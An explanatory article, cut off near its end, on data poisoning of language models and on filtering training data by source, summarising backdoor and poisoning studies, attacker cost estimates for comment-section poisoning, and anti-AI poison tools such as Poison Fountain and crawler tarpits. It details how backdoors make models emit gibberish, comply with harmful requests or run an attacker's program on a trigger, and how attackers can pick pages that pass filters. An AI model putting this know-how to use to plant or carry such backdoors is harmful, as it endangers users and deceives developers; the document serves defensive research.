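# Filtering training data by source to prevent poisoning, and attackers who adapt to the filter

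## What is data poisoning, and what does it mean to filter by source?

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to get material into its training data. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known case dates from 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

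Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are unusually exposed to poisoning because their developers train them on text from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with ordinary computer security, which uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders away, whereas dataset builders often welcome data from outsiders. One defence is to filter by source, which means dropping or limiting material from suspicious websites, accounts or contributors before training starts.

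### What a poisoner may want

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse at its whole job. A standard example is an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter that scores messages by the words in them. The attacker sends junk messages stuffed with words from legitimate emails. Once the filter trains on those messages labeled as spam, it gives legitimate emails higher spam scores, and the user starts losing real mail. NIST points out that these attacks are usually easy to notice because the model's accuracy drops.

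A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the earliest demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the usual evaluations can miss a backdoor, because the attacker wants the model to work normally whenever the trigger is absent.

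A poisoner may also want to shift what a model says about one subject, without using a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) mixed invented questions and answers into web text and trained small language models on it. The invented text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and made up 0.1% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. Training both models further on clean chat and safety data closed most of that gap, to 54.0% against 51.3%. Commercial models are far larger, so these percentages do not apply to them directly.

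### From web page to training corpus

A curation pipeline turns crawled web pages into a training corpus through extraction, filtering and deduplication. Suppose a motoring blog publishes a comparison of two family cars, and a stranger leaves a comment underneath. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives enough detail to follow such a page through the whole pipeline.

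The blog's owner controls the first step by deciding what the post says, whether strangers may comment, and whether to ask crawlers to stay away. Whoever runs the crawler controls the next step, which is fetching a copy of the page. This is either the model's developer or Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives the web and offers the archive for free. Common Crawl saves each page as the server delivers it, before any scripts run, so the archive includes comments that are part of the page's code but not advertisements that a script loads later.

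The model's developer then decides what to do with the page. The Olmo 3 team took 104 Common Crawl archives, the last from December 2024, and ran a program that removes each page's code and keeps its readable text. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, most comments survived this step along with the post above them. The team then checked each document's web address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites. If the motoring blog is not on the list, the page passes this check regardless of its content.

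The team then filtered by the text itself, removing documents that were too short or too long or had too many symbols, repetitive text or common spam phrases. They also used a language classifier to keep only English. The address check and these rules together cut the number of documents from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion.

Deduplication removed most of the rest. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents. Deleting near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, left 9.8 billion. The team kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-copies. Finally, the team cut repeated passages out of the surviving documents, which left 9.7 billion.

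The team then sorted the documents into 24 topics and used a classifier to score each document for quality. The classifier's positive examples were mostly chat transcripts and plain-language explanations, and its negative examples were general web text. Documents with higher scores were more likely to be selected, and some were included more than once. The final mix holds 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original number, though a large share of those removed were duplicates. The selected documents supplied 76% of the tokens in the main training run. Other teams order the steps differently. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, applied its blocklist before extracting any text, and *CuraWeb* (2026), an English one, removed exact duplicates before checking addresses.

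A poisoner on the outside controls very little of this directly, so success is a matter of odds. Graf and colleagues write the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempted insertion ends up in the final training corpus, as a product:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, given injectable) × P(not filtered, given captured and injectable)

Site owners largely determine the first factor, since they decide who can post. The second depends on the crawler and the extraction program, and the third depends on the developer's filters. If any one factor is close to zero, the attack fails regardless of the other two.

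### Filtering by source

The pipeline above uses two kinds of filter. A source filter drops, limits or down-weights data according to where it came from, such as a domain, the owner of a page, an account, or a participant in shared training, where many parties contribute to one model. A content filter drops data according to what it says or looks like, regardless of who supplied it. The address blocklist is a source filter, while the spam-phrase rules and the quality classifier are content filters. The blocklist would drop a well-written article on a blocked domain, which the content filters might keep, and would let through gibberish on a university's server, which the content filters would drop.

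Source filters for web corpora usually remove only a small share of documents. The *CuraWeb* blocklist, which combines public lists with the team's own rules to exclude spam and adult sites, removed 2.3 billion of 41.4 billion documents, or 5.5%. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a recent set of Portuguese models, uses blocklists to exclude low-quality or inappropriate websites. A site created to poison a model does not have to fit any of these categories.

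A blocklist is one kind of source filter. Every kind can let poison in or throw honest data away, but these errors come about differently in each.

| Form | Rule | How poison gets in | How honest data gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Exclude the listed sources | The hostile source is new, or nobody has noticed it | A listing is mistaken or out of date |
| Allowlist | Admit only the listed sources | Someone plants material on a listed source | Good sources that nobody has vetted stay out |
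| Reputation score | Admit sources whose past record is good enough | A source with a good record turns hostile or changes hands | New and obscure sources have no record |
| Cap per source | Take at most a fixed amount from each source | The attacker spreads the material over many sources | Large honest sites lose most of their pages |
| Down-weighting | Keep doubtful sources but count them for less | The poison keeps some of its influence | Honest pages from those sources count for less too |

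The main difference between a blocklist and an allowlist is that a blocklist admits sources nobody has examined, which are nearly all the sources on the web, and an allowlist excludes them. Developers also mix the two approaches. The Olmo 3 team collected academic papers with a separate crawl that started from scholarly sites and paper repositories, which is closer to an allowlist but not a strict one. Graf and colleagues suggest down-weighting or flagging pages where anyone can post without logging in.

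All of these rules assume that where data came from is evidence of who controls it. Often it is, but the motoring blog has at least two authors, and its address identifies only the owner. Control can also change while the address stays the same. NIST gives the example of a dataset published as a list of web addresses, where an attacker buys some of the domains and replaces their content.

A fuller record of where a piece of data came from and who could have changed it, called its provenance, would settle such cases. Part of that record is easy to supply. A dataset's publisher can issue cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files, so that anyone who downloads the data can check that the files haven't changed since. This check cannot detect poison that was already present when the publisher computed the hashes.

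Even on so loose an assumption, filtering by source is attractive because the corpus is so large. A person who spent one second on each of the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix, without stopping, would need about a hundred years. NIST says that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult, and spot checks give little assurance when a few hundred bad documents can be enough for a backdoor. A decision about a domain covers every page on it, including pages added later. It also doesn't require anyone to know what the poison looks like, which is an advantage over a content filter when the poison is an ordinary-sounding opinion about cars.

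### Attackers who adapt

How well a source filter works depends on what the attacker knows about it. A static attack is designed without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and designs the attack to pass it. This may take little effort to learn for open corpora, because their developers publish the filters and an attacker can run the same tools before posting anything.

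Email spammers can be static or adaptive. A static spammer sends everything from one server. Once Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists of email senders, lists the server's address, every mail system that uses the list can reject its messages. An adaptive spammer spreads the mail over many addresses, domains and internet providers, and changes them often. Spamhaus calls this "snowshoe" spam, because a snowshoe spreads a walker's weight over a wider area. The total volume is large, but each address sends too little to trigger automatic blocking or damage its reputation score.

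Spamhaus also quotes one seller of this kind of service, who asked $70,875 a month for nine blocks of addresses spread over at least five providers and promised to replace any blocks that ended up on a blocklist. At 256 addresses to a block, that is roughly $31 per address per month. The blocklist therefore cost spammers money, and some of them paid. Spamhaus responded with an automatic list of single addresses, which removes an address a few days after it and its neighbours stop sending spam. It also gave providers a way to report addresses listed by mistake, acknowledging that a faster list catches some innocent senders.

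Spammers also adapt to content filters. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, studied senders who add words typical of legitimate mail until a message passes. More generally, *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, pointed out in 2004 that almost all data mining methods assume that whatever produces the data does not react to the analyst. Spammers do react, and a filter can get worse quickly after its release as they learn to defeat it.

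Snowshoe spam is close to a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many separate sources. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a network of computers that share work without a central server could ensure that each entity (the party that really exists) had only one identity (what it presents to others). Suppose every newcomer must solve a puzzle that takes up a computer's whole capacity. A party with ten times the capacity of the weakest honest member can then pass for ten members. If the puzzles arrive at different times, a single machine can solve them one after another and pass for any number. Letting members vouch for newcomers does not help, because once there are enough false members, they can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions too unrealistic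 for a large system.

Aspnes's lecture notes, *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), describe the web and email as systems that anyone can join, and add that such systems are especially vulnerable when new identities are free. A domain name costs money, but registering one shows only that somebody controls the site, and there is no general limit on how many sites one person may control. Under a cap of a thousand documents per domain, a poisoner with a hundred domains can therefore supply a hundred thousand documents.

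## How much does a source filter raise the attacker's costs?

An attacker who needs n poisoned documents in the final corpus has to make about n/p attempts, where p is the probability that any one attempt gets a document into the corpus. A filter increases the number of attempts needed by lowering p. Cutting p to a tenth means ten times as many attempts, but that may still be a small number if n is small, so n matters as much as p. Researchers have estimated both, but for different kinds of poison, so the estimates are hard to combine.

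### How many poisoned documents are enough?

In early experiments on pretraining, the long first phase of training on web text, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data in which 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with standard post-training, using example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. Three of their attacks were backdoors, which made the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. A fourth made the model favour a chosen product or a false fact without any trigger. All except the harmful-requests backdoor still had a measurable effect after post-training, and the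 gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of tokens were poisoned.

All of these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. The results therefore don't show whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned tokens or on their number. If the share matters, an attacker has to plant ten times as much when the corpus grows tenfold, so large developers get some protection from using so much data. If the number matters, a larger corpus gives no protection and offers the attacker more places to post.

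*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes an experiment that separated the two. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text. The corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

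The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The team tested each model by comparing its output with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

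Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, mostly shows the same pattern. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that it made little difference to how many poisoned examples an attack needed. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs testing a backdoor in how a 4-billion-parameter model uses software tools. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it commonly did with about 1,000 or more. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports an exception, in which 600 poisoned examples meant to instil a persona had almost no effect alongside up to 1,000 clean examples, but with 20,000 clean examples the models showed the persona in over 70% of tests. Adding clean data had this effect only when it was of the same kind as the poisoned data.

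The usual estimate that an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents should be treated with some care, because it comes from tests with gibberish, which is about the easiest behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues measured it during pretraining and didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. They also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More training on clean web text weakened it slowly. A short round of fine-tuning on German questions with English answers, a stand-in for safety training, removed it almost completely from a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

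Harder behaviours take more poisoned documents to plant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that makes a command-line agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models as agents on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at any of the three model sizes they tried. With 2,500, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the program at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. When poison made up 0.1% of tokens, or about half a million documents, the figure was 92.7% with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, but 10.5% with a rare string of symbols.

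The 250 gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000, while the 2,500 poisoned documents in the agent experiment were about 200 tokens each by calculation, for a total of roughly half a million. Similar amounts of poisoned text produced a reliable gibberish backdoor in one experiment and a barely detectable agent backdoor in the other. A few hundred documents is a reasonable value of n for a simple backdoor in a raw model, but it could be too low by a factor of a thousand for the attacks that developers worry about most.

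### From a comment box to a training corpus

The best estimate of p comes from Graf and colleagues, who asked whether text posted in public comment sections reaches a training corpus. Earlier work on poisoning web data focused mostly on buying domains and editing Wikipedia, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 team's web-scale corpus. Comment sections are spread over a vast number of unrelated sites, and an attacker can post in them without owning a site, as the stranger did on the motoring blog.

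The estimate multiplies the three probabilities introduced earlier, for posting, capture and filtering. Posting poison on real websites would have risked harming their users, so the team worked with pages that Common Crawl had already archived. They searched 181,857 of these pages for the traces that commenting software leaves in a page's code and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced the existing comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction program, which kept 71.9% of them. Finally they put the pages through the filters from the Dolma 3 pipeline, and 5.5% passed. The result was

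0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%, although the introduction to the same paper gives 0.15%.

The first factor is probably too high because it counts all pages that display comments, including many where strangers can't post. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment software, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, had forms that allowed posting without an account. Counting only pages with such forms would cut the first factor to about 0.8%. Even these forms may have spam protection that isn't visible in the archived page. An attacker can open accounts where they are required, but that makes each attempt more work.

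The third factor measures the combined effect of source filtering and other filters. The first group of filters combined address blocklists with rules about length, symbols and repetition, and 28.8% of the pages passed it. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the English pages passed the quality classifier. Graf and colleagues don't report how many pages the blocklists removed by themselves. The language test accounts for a large part of the loss, but it offers little defence because an attacker who wants to influence an English-language model can post on English pages.

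These filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment of under forty words is a small part of the text on most pages. With the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, compared with 5.5% with the poison, a difference the team did not consider significant. They also had a language model, GPT-4.1, rewrite poisoned comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but survival did not improve significantly. If the wording of the comment decided the outcome, the rewriting should have helped somewhat. The outcome seems to depend mostly on the page that hosts the comment, so a comment on the motoring blog gets through if the blog does.

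Limited evidence from a real corpus suggests that filters let through a few per cent of unwanted pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched two Common Crawl crawls for pages from a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of junk. It found 36, one of which was in the released FineWeb corpus.

The simulation left out the Olmo 3 pipeline's filter that cuts repeated passages out of documents, which might remove one comment pasted under thousands of posts. The team did test deduplication of whole documents, but it had no effect because the same comment under two different posts leaves two different documents. Varying the comment's wording would get around the passage filter, and Graf and colleagues note that language models make it easy to produce many versions.

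### Advertisements and rewritten text

The same calculation can show that a route is closed, as it does for advertisements. Anyone can buy space on thousands of respectable sites, and the sites' owners don't approve each advertisement. But when Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% held only an empty placeholder, which a script fills when somebody opens the page. None of the slots contained a text advertisement, so the second factor was practically zero.

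Some crawlers do run a page's scripts, so the team also loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another site, whose content the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was suggested search topics or stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. Advertising networks didn't design this isolation to prevent poisoning, but it stops this kind of advertisement as well on a trusted newspaper's site as on an unknown blog. The study didn't cover sponsored articles or other advertising that a site's owner places directly.

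After filtering, some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter, inserted four kinds of poison, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters meant to teach a gibberish backdoor survived on 1.2% of pages, and verbatim repetition meant to teach a model to leak its instructions survived on 1.0%. For the backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, the harmful content survived on 70.0% of pages, but the trigger survived on only 6.7%. A plain claim that one company is better than another survived on 65.3%.

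Rewriting would therefore multiply the number of attempts by more than eighty for the gibberish backdoor and by about one and a half for the claim. The figure of 250 documents comes from gibberish poison, which rewriting destroys. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for poison that survives rewriting. The agent backdoor lies somewhere in between, since Hu and colleagues stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, and a paraphrase might preserve a plausible file path better than a meaningless string, though neither team tested this.

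### What surviving comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues tested whether comments that reach the corpus have any effect. They ran the company-preference experiment, described earlier for their largest model, with five model sizes and three poison rates. The later training on clean chat and safety data is called instruction tuning. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model preferred the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did.

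| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% of tokens poisoned | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
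| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the effect of poisoning at a rate of 0.1% is about the same at every model size, while at 0.001% it grows with model size. One explanation is that the number of poisoned tokens matters here too. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a larger model saw more poisoned tokens at the same rate. That works out to somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens for both the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% and the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01%, whose preferences shifted by 11.1 and 9.5 points. The similarity is only suggestive, because model size and other factors also differ between the two.

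Instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The scores come from twenty held-out questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a remaining shift of two or three points could easily be chance. Most of the experiments presented the poison as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a content filter could pick out by its labels. Poison without labels shifted the models about as much before tuning, but after tuning the largest model's shift was −0.3 points.

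The agent backdoor showed the opposite trend. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, with the file-path trigger and 0.1% of tokens poisoned, its success rate after all post-training rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The difference may arise because ordinary chat data gives a model some practice in comparing things fairly, while clean training does nothing to change a rule about what to do on seeing a particular path. Neither trend is a safe guide to much larger commercial models.

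Comments are also short, at roughly 50 tokens each, so the lowest poison rate in the 1.3-billion-parameter model corresponds to about 10,000 surviving comments and the highest to about a million. An attacker who wants to shift opinions therefore has to get far more comments into the corpus than the 250 in the usual estimate.

### The cost of 250 poisoned pages

The following calculation still uses 250, because it is the best-known figure and the ratios would be the same for any other. Graf and colleagues calculated how many pages an attacker who posts indiscriminately would need, and judged that automated commenting could make 100,000 to a million attempts. The table applies their measured values to attackers who choose their pages with increasing care, so its figures are calculated rather than observed in an attack.

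| Where the attacker posts | Chance per attempt | Attempts for 250 poisoned pages |
|---|---|---|
| Any page in the crawl | 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13% | about 190,000 |
| Only pages that accept comments | 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 4.0% | about 6,300 |
| Only pages that accept comments and are of a kind known to pass the filters | 0.719 ≈ 72% | about 350 |

The drop from 190,000 to 6,300 comes from ruling out pages without a comment box, not from filtering. Anyone can see whether a page has a comment box, and an attempt on a page without one takes almost no effort. The filters account only for the ratio of 6,300 to 350, which is about eighteen. An attacker who ignores the filters therefore has to do about eighteen times as much work as one who knows which pages pass. An attacker who knows only that the corpus is in English, and posts accordingly, reduces that work by a factor of about two and a half.

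The most important assumption is that the host page determines the filter's verdict. The evidence is that the gap between natural and poisoned comments is small and that rewording did not help. If the poison caused the whole gap, about a quarter of the pages that normally pass would fail once they carried it, and the last row would rise from 350 to about 460. The assumption would not hold for a filter that examined comments separately from the surrounding page, and choosing good pages would then help the attacker much less.

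The calculation also assumes that the attacker can predict which pages will pass the filter. This is realistic for a corpus like Dolma 3, whose developers release their tools, but commercial developers mostly keep their filters private. An attacker might still guess that a well-written English article on an established site is more likely to pass than a page of product listings. Such guesses would put the figure between 350 and 6,300.

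The formula omits some costs. A moderator may delete the comment before the crawler returns, and the sites that pass quality filters may well be the ones with attentive moderators. A developer may also train on only a sample of the pages that pass, as the Olmo 3 team did. If each attempt costs c and learning about the filter costs F, the attacker's total cost is roughly F + cn/p. Choosing better pages raises p, but it may also raise c. The attacker incurs F only once, so learning about the filter is most worthwhile when n is large. To get 10,000 comments into the corpus, as in the opinion experiment, an attacker would need about 7.4 million attempts on random pages but about 14,000 on well-chosen ones.

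With a source filter alone, an attacker needs 1/(1 − f) times as many attempts, where f is the fraction of pages the filter rejects among those where the attacker would otherwise have posted successfully. The *CuraWeb* blocklist removed 5.5% of documents. If it removed the same proportion of an attacker's pages, the attacker would need about 6% more attempts. A filter that rejected 90% of those pages would multiply the attempts by ten, and an allowlist that admitted only 1% would multiply them by a hundred. These figures apply only if the attacker chooses pages without regard to the list. If the attacker posts only on pages that the list admits, f is zero and no extra attempts are needed, however strict the list is.

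Even if the filter's rule is public, the attacker cannot make up for losing the pages that the attack depends on. Dropping low-quality sites leaves plenty of good sites with comment sections, so the attacker moves to those. Dropping or down-weighting pages with open comment forms, as Graf and colleagues suggest, leaves this attacker with fewer pages to move to. The developer would also lose the articles above those comments, including the motoring blog's comparison of family cars.

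## What do the filters used on real web corpora stop, and what do they cost?

Most public web corpora filter by source using blocklists of web addresses. These lists exist mainly to keep out pornography, so they would reject very few of an attacker's pages. The filters that remove most of a crawl examine the text instead of the source. They discard a lot of honest writing and don't check whether what they keep is true.

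### Blocklists from school networks

Many developers start from the same blocklist, known as UT1 after the university in Toulouse that hosts it. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that schools usually use it to control internet access. People and automated searches add entries, and its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week. The list is divided into categories, such as adult sites, gambling and blogs, and each developer chooses which to apply.

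*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the size of each blocklist category that the Technology Innovation Institute team chose for its corpus. Adult sites make up about 4.52 million of the 4.57 million entries, or 99%. Phishing and malware sites add 42,445, and all other categories, including dating, gambling and hate speech, total fewer than 8,000. No category covers propaganda or false information. The team also rejected web addresses that contained one clearly pornographic word or two milder ones.

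Later corpora adopted this approach. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes using a blocklist to remove adult content from FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and *FineWeb2* does the same for other languages. Dolma 3 reuses the RefinedWeb and FineWeb lists.

These lists remove very little. The RefinedWeb team's list matched 0.73% of the 832 million pages they tried it on. *Olmo 3* reports that the address filters for Dolma 3 removed 0.9% of documents. *FLUX* (2026) reports that UT1 matched 0.26% of a sample from a 2025 crawl, and that rules about words in the address added less than 0.1%. A list that removes 0.9% of documents would increase the number of attempts an attacker needs by less than 1%, and perhaps by even less for someone posting on ordinary sites such as the motoring blog.

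Developers also sometimes block sites for reasons other than distrust. The RefinedWeb team blocked Wikipedia, Reddit, GitHub and Stack Overflow, partly so that other developers could later add curated copies of those sites without creating duplicates. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* describes blocking Wikipedia because the team planned to use Wikipedia's own download instead. Poison on a blocked site may therefore still get into the training data through a separately added copy.

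Penedo and colleagues mention an older source filter that did depend on a kind of trust. WebText, the training set for OpenAI's GPT-2, contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, a score based on other users' votes. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used it to filter pages from Common Crawl. The classifier judged a page by its text, not its source, so a page no longer needed a link from Reddit if its text resembled pages that had one.

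### Filters that work on the text

Content filters remove far more than address lists do. The FineWeb team made a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, by having a language model rate pages for educational value and training a classifier on the ratings. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cut-off score of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion tokens and a cut-off of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion. The stricter cut-off discards about 91% of FineWeb, which has already passed every other filter.

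Simpler rules can also remove a lot of text. C4, a corpus built from a 2019 crawl, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule alone would remove about 30% of their tokens. C4's other rules together removed about 7% and gave better results than the punctuation rule on a test of commonsense reasoning, so Penedo and colleagues adopted those and left out the punctuation rule.

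They made such choices by training small models on differently filtered data and comparing their test scores. This is a sensible way to find useful training text, but it doesn't measure whether the text is accurate or somebody planted it. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that some of their poison would probably get past most filters because it was in English and had none of the usual signs of junk. Since then, opponents of AI have started producing junk and poison on purpose, which gives researchers more realistic material for their tests.

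### Poison Fountain and the crawler tarpits

In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described data poisoning as both a form of protest and a security concern. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by researchers mostly at CISPA, a German centre for information security, studies the tools in detail. The team collected 931,640 Reddit posts about AI and identified 3,312 that discussed specific actions against it, of which only 4.6% concerned data poisoning. The team then tested three tools.

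Poison Fountain is an online service that generates faulty text and code. A website owner who thinks a visitor is an AI crawler can forward the visitor's request to the service, which returns a new document each time. Most of the text looks like technical documentation. Three annotators checked 322 of the documents for invented or misused programming functions, false claims and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents.

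The other two tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are crawler tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by leading it through an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes picks each word based on which words tend to follow the previous ones, so short phrases look normal but the page as a whole makes no sense. Iocaine's pages contain titles and links but no article. In a local test, a crawler ran out of pages on an ordinary site after 395 requests, but after 1,500 requests to Iocaine it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. Capping how much is taken from each source would stop such a maze from filling a crawl.

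To find out whether any of this reaches training data, the CISPA team searched Reddit for public addresses where such tools were running. They identified eight and looked for them in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. Three had pages in the archives that contained the tools' output, with a total of 564 distinct documents:

| Source | Distinct documents in Common Crawl |
|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 495 |
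| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 55 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 |

The developers of the tools ran all three sites, so these numbers are little help in estimating how much poison comes from other people's websites. The team found one independent site using Poison Fountain, but Common Crawl had no record of the site.

The single junk page in the released FineWeb corpus came from the Nepenthes maze and included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch". FineWeb's language filter scored it 0.985 for English. The team's reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, so one page in 36 getting through is about what they would expect.

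### Which filters removed the poison?

The team ran the tools' output through reconstructions of four public pipelines. The three text pipelines were FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, which uses a trained quality classifier as its last step. For comparison, the team also ran real web pages and documentation through the same filters. The table shows the percentage of documents that passed each pipeline.

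| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

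DCLM-baseline kept only 0.1% of Poison Fountain text, but it also removed nearly 99% of the pages that had already passed FineWeb's filters. Without the earlier filtering steps, its quality classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from the crawl.

The 13.0% for FineWeb is misleading in a similar way. One rule, which requires most of the words in a document to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain removals. Technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols, so it often fails this rule whether or not it is accurate. C4 doesn't have the rule, which probably explains why about half of the poison survived there. C4 kept 46.8% of the English pages in the unfiltered crawl, so Poison Fountain text survived slightly more often than ordinary English web pages.

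The fourth pipeline, from the code model StarCoder2, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Filtering barely changed the share of checked documents that were defective, from 66.5% to 65.2%. The filters look for problems such as overly long lines and automatically generated files, and Poison Fountain's code has few of these. A pipeline like StarCoder2's would collect this code only if it were in a public repository, and the test assumed that somebody had put it there.

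Small changes in format can affect whether a page passes the filters more than its content does. FineWeb's filters kept 69.1% of the archived pages from the blogger's home-made tarpit, a much higher share than for Nepenthes. To find out why, the CISPA team built pages in the same format and filled them with nonsense from their own generator. The filters kept 91.9% of these pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop, but only 16.4% when the full stops were missing.

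The team also tested three poisoning attacks from earlier research that were known to affect models. The rates at which poisoned documents and their clean originals survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions survived more often.

These experiments provide almost no evidence about address lists. The appendix of *Anti-AI in the Wild* lists a URL filter as the first step in FineWeb's pipeline but names none for the other three pipelines, and it doesn't report separately what that filter removed. Most of the test documents came straight from Poison Fountain or from software on the team's own computers, so they had no crawled web address that a list could have matched. The page in the released corpus is better evidence, because the FineWeb developers did apply their blocklist and it evidently didn't stop that page.

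### Checking facts or checking sources

These filters measure features such as sentence length, punctuation, repetition and resemblance to good writing. These features can distinguish an article from a navigation menu, but a false statement can have all the same features as a true one. For example, changing "Python 3.11" to "Python 3.20" makes a sentence wrong but no less fluent.

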